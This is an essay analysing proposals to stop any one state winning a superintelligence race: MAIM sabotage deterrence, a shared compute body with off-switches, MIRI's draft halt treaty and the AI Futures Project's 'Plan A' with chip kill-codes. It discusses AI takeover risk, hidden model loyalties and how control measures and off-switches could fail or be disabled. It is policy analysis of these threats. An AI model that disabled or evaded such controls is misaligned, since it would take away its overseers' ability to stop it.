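"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with the only superintelligence would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals such as Russia would not rely on an American promise to use the system peacefully, and even allies would worry that the leading state might lose control of its AI. The most likely route to such a lead is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

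Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage would be feasible. The leading projects depend on data centres that cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three premises, using China and the United States as the example, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

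1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. China will therefore attack American AI projects, and delay them by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold. The numbers are personal guesses, but they show that an argument with three plausible steps can have an improbable conclusion.

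There are reasons to doubt each step. Even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads could be enough to deter an attack. China might also expect to catch up by stealing American models. If it chose sabotage, it could begin with cyberattacks, then hire criminals to cut cables, and eventually fire missiles at data centres. The most extreme action on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would burn out electronics across the country. China might hesitate well before that point, and Washington might think it was bluffing.

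### Missed signs and false alarms

Several critics doubted that rivals could detect the advances they were supposed to deter. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Jason Ross Arnold worried that a sudden advance would catch other states unprepared, and Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worried that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft agreement, thought intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond.

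Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers people who blame MAIM for the danger, but MAIM's supporters still have to show that it makes the race safer. They recommend inspections, shared information and agreed steps of escalation. These would help, but rivals would have to negotiate them, so the safer version of MAIM depends on the kind of cooperation that the basic version was meant to do without.

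The critics also said that MAIM had no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion is one, and that a vague line can deter too. American generals have suggested that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but the threat still seems to deter rivals.

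But an attack on a power grid is easier to recognise than the moment when AI takes over AI research. A state could increase its computing power and automation gradually, without giving its rivals an obvious reason to strike. Even after reading Anthropic's confidential risk report, METR could say only that it was plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold. A foreign intelligence agency would have less evidence, and might have to use it to decide whether to bomb a target.

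Rehman and colleagues raised the more basic problem that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project, since it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the state keeps going. The state would have to spend money on protecting its computers that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then consider "sober next steps", which might mean missile strikes.

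MAIM gives power only to states that can sabotage a rival's data centres, such as the United States, China and perhaps Russia. Most countries could not deter anyone, and nothing in the theory prevents the United States and China from leaving each other's projects alone and sabotaging everyone else's.

If the leading state pulled further ahead, the balance would also last only while that state's computers remained vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would find alarming, but the fear of sabotage gives states a strong reason to protect them. If a leader could use better AI to defend its data centres, its rivals would have to strike before it did so, which would push them to act early, when their evidence was weakest.

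### A shared body that its members can switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would give weaker states some of this power. Participating states would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few remote sites and develop AI there on everyone's behalf. The organization is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common executive soon after the Second World War.

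The organization could punish a state that broke the rules by denying it the best AI models, then all advanced models, and finally computing power. Harsher penalties would need the support of more members. The members could also act against the organization. Perhaps 30 per cent of them, voting together, could turn off its computers remotely, and as a last resort any state with suitable weapons could destroy the computing sites.

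If there were a hundred members with one vote each, any thirty could halt the AI even if the United States, China and all the other members wanted it to continue. The two great powers could not dominate the others through the voting rules. But if they seized the sites and disabled the off-switches, only the few states with long-range weapons could do anything about it, and those states would have to be willing to fight both powers at once.

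The organization itself might be a greater danger. It would have the most capable AI and most of the chips needed to build a better one, and it would monitor how everyone else used AI. That would make it very close to an enforcing coalition with a stabilizing AI. The proposal would let it use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences, and would give its leaders fixed terms. The off-switches are a better safeguard because a minority can use them, but they would not help against officials who had already copied a model to computers elsewhere.

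No member should be able to gain a large lead, because they would all use the same AI systems. But as algorithms improved, the organization would have to take control of smaller and smaller projects to prevent such a lead.

The proposal relies on coercion to get started. France, Britain and other willing states would warn that they might act against anyone who automated AI research outside a cooperative arrangement. They would start with measures such as trade restrictions and cyberattacks, and might eventually fire missiles at data centres. Its author thinks early warnings would encourage cooperation but is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. That caution is sensible, because a French threat could persuade the United States either to negotiate or to move its data centres underground and speed up its research.

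### A halt that binds its enforcers

Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in November 2025 that forbids everyone, including the United States and China, from building the superintelligence they are racing toward. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones need no approval. Because the ban binds the United States and China too, it supports MIRI's reply to people who fear government power.

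The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. Enforcement would therefore extend beyond data centres to people, and members would interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

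An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its members at first are the United States and China, and it might add others later. Both must agree to any active decision, and either can veto the technical staff's recommendations. The head of the technical staff can change some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but a change lasts only thirty days unless the council approves it. Other states may suggest amendments, but the council can rewrite the whole agreement without their votes.

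Because the United States and China must both agree to the council's decisions, the council is a poor judge of its own members. Any state can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, since the draft does not exclude members from decisions about themselves.

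Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting each power use its own intelligence services to watch the other. Any member with credible evidence of a serious violation can also take the draft's "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, without first asking the council. The final sanction between Washington and Beijing is therefore much the same as under MAIM, although routine inspections would give them better evidence and an agreed limit would make it clearer what counts as cheating.

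States that refuse to sign would face the same measures. They could not obtain AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence. Members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, but could skip those steps in an emergency. Under the draft, any unauthorised AI development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a country that trained a large medical model without permission could become a target.

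The draft restricts the use of force. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker has to explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not take territory, overthrow the government or seize resources. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto any criticism of their own attacks. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the requirements.

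The two powers could therefore dominate the rest of the world if they worked together. Excluded states have a weaker complaint here, because the two powers must obey the limit too. But the technical staff can authorise exceptions for activities they consider safe, including training runs above the limit. If both powers supported an exception for a large AI of their own, no other member could veto it.

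The agreement has no end date. A member can leave after a year's notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards, so leaving would not free it from the limit. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Because amendments need both powers' consent, either could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

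If everyone obeyed, neither side's AI could pull far ahead. A country that cheated might still move quickly, because the draft lets countries keep existing chips to run the AI they already have. If those chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a cheat might need ten years or more to rebuild, giving other states much longer to respond. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive rule because people would lose much less under it. They also mention stronger protections, such as off-switches that each power could use on the other's chips, or data centres in third countries.

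### Plan A

These protections are essential to the plan in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. *AI 2040* has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. Vice President JD Vance read their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The new scenario describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that month, Kokotajlo says the authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

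Both governments would declare where their AI chips were and let the other side monitor them. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan. The group calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to reach a decisive strategic advantage. The governments would raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They would use AIs at that level to work on alignment, and could extend the pause if the work failed.

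The plan would spread power in several ways. Because the leaders could not race ahead, companies in other countries would have time to catch up. AI developers would have to publish how they trained their models, which would help outsiders spot a hidden bias or a secret loyalty. Kokotajlo compares this to the list of ingredients on food. Governments would also share the profits of AI with citizens who had lost their jobs. Each country would supervise its own companies and other countries would check the results, without a global regulator.

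Kokotajlo admitted to 80,000 Hours that these measures would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He suggested that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee could oversee the president's decisions about AI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the measures also leave a gap if the American government takes over its AI companies. Several competing American projects could then become one under the president's control.

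Other countries would have little say under Plan A. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes them as observers with something short of a real vote, who would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in return. He thinks the plan doesn't strictly need them, because no other country can do much with AI. The two great powers could therefore dominate the rest, much as they could under MIRI's draft, though Plan A's openness would make this harder to do in secret.

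In Alexander's account, the balance between the two powers is temporary. Once people are very confident that AI is fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders would still run everyday government, but the AI could stop any of them from launching a coup or a war. This would come close to Goertzel's AI Nanny, and everyone would depend on the people who judged the AI ready and chose its values.

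### Keeping Plan A reversible

Plan A would allow the world's computing power to keep growing. If the agreement failed, rivals could restart the race with far more chips than they had before the agreement. The plan therefore includes a way to destroy the new chips, which Kokotajlo calls mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo suggests two methods. In the first, chips in American data centres would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In the second, the United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country within American reach, such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's data centres, though the owners would probably destroy their own chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start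 a world war than missiles landing near Washington. The host countries would also gain some influence, since they could ask for part-ownership or the right to see what the computers were doing.

The most detailed criticism is Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which compares the extra chips to dry wood filling a city with a fire outside its gates. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year without Plan A.

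| When the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | How much faster | How long the explosion takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

A lead of a few days could then be decisive. The victim would have to notice the cheating, agree on what it meant and destroy the data centres before the cheating party finished its new AI or copied it elsewhere. The cheating party might also have disabled the off-switches in secret or sent troops to guard the data centres.

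Forethought's main doubt is whether the victim of cheating would choose to act. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because the other would strike back. The same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres if the United States cheated, since the United States would then destroy China's. But Plan A works only if China is willing to destroy them anyway. The plan would also let each side destroy the other's new chip factories and robots, because otherwise the cheat could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, those factories and robots would make up most of the economy.

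China would also come out weaker. In the plan's forecast for 2040, China has 20 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States has 35 per cent. Both would keep some older chips in storage, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. If both destroyed everything except these stored chips, China's computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth. A Chinese leader would need to be very afraid of misaligned AI to order China's share of the destruction.

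One possible fix in Forethought's note is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect cheating. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also bring back the stabilizing AI that a balance among rivals was supposed to avoid. An error by that AI could destroy much of the world economy.

A third strong power would complicate enforcement further. Suppose Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within American reach and the rest within China's. The United States could then destroy only some of Europe's computers itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. If China and Europe were cheating together, the United States could not stop them. Spreading AI more widely therefore makes it harder for one state to dominate, but can also make an agreement harder to enforce.

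Forethought also worries that Plan A would help China catch up, because American companies would have to publish their algorithms while China gained more chips. If the deal then failed, China might win the race, which Forethought thinks would probably produce a single global dictator. Even so, Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A and thinks it would reduce the danger of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the danger of such a dictatorship. China would be unlikely to sign a deal that kept it permanently behind, so any agreement would probably require the US to give up some of its lead.

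Some readers thought the plan restricted research too little. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one argued that open research could lead to an algorithm so efficient that anyone could build superintelligence on modest hardware. This reader wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then learn of any such algorithm, and each could use it without the other knowing. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from smaller groups, but it would leave it solely with the two governments, which are best able to misuse it.

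Forethought leans towards limiting chips instead. Governments would stop building new chip factories and data centres, and let AI improve slowly through better software. The disadvantages are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that plentiful chips make it possible to run large models whose reasoning people can read. But governments could start with few chips and allow more later, whereas hardly any would agree to destroy factories their economies had come to depend on. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, the plan's own supporters accept that a version like this would be easier to enforce. It would not stop the United States and China from combining against everyone else, but if one of them cheated, the other would have more time to notice and respond.
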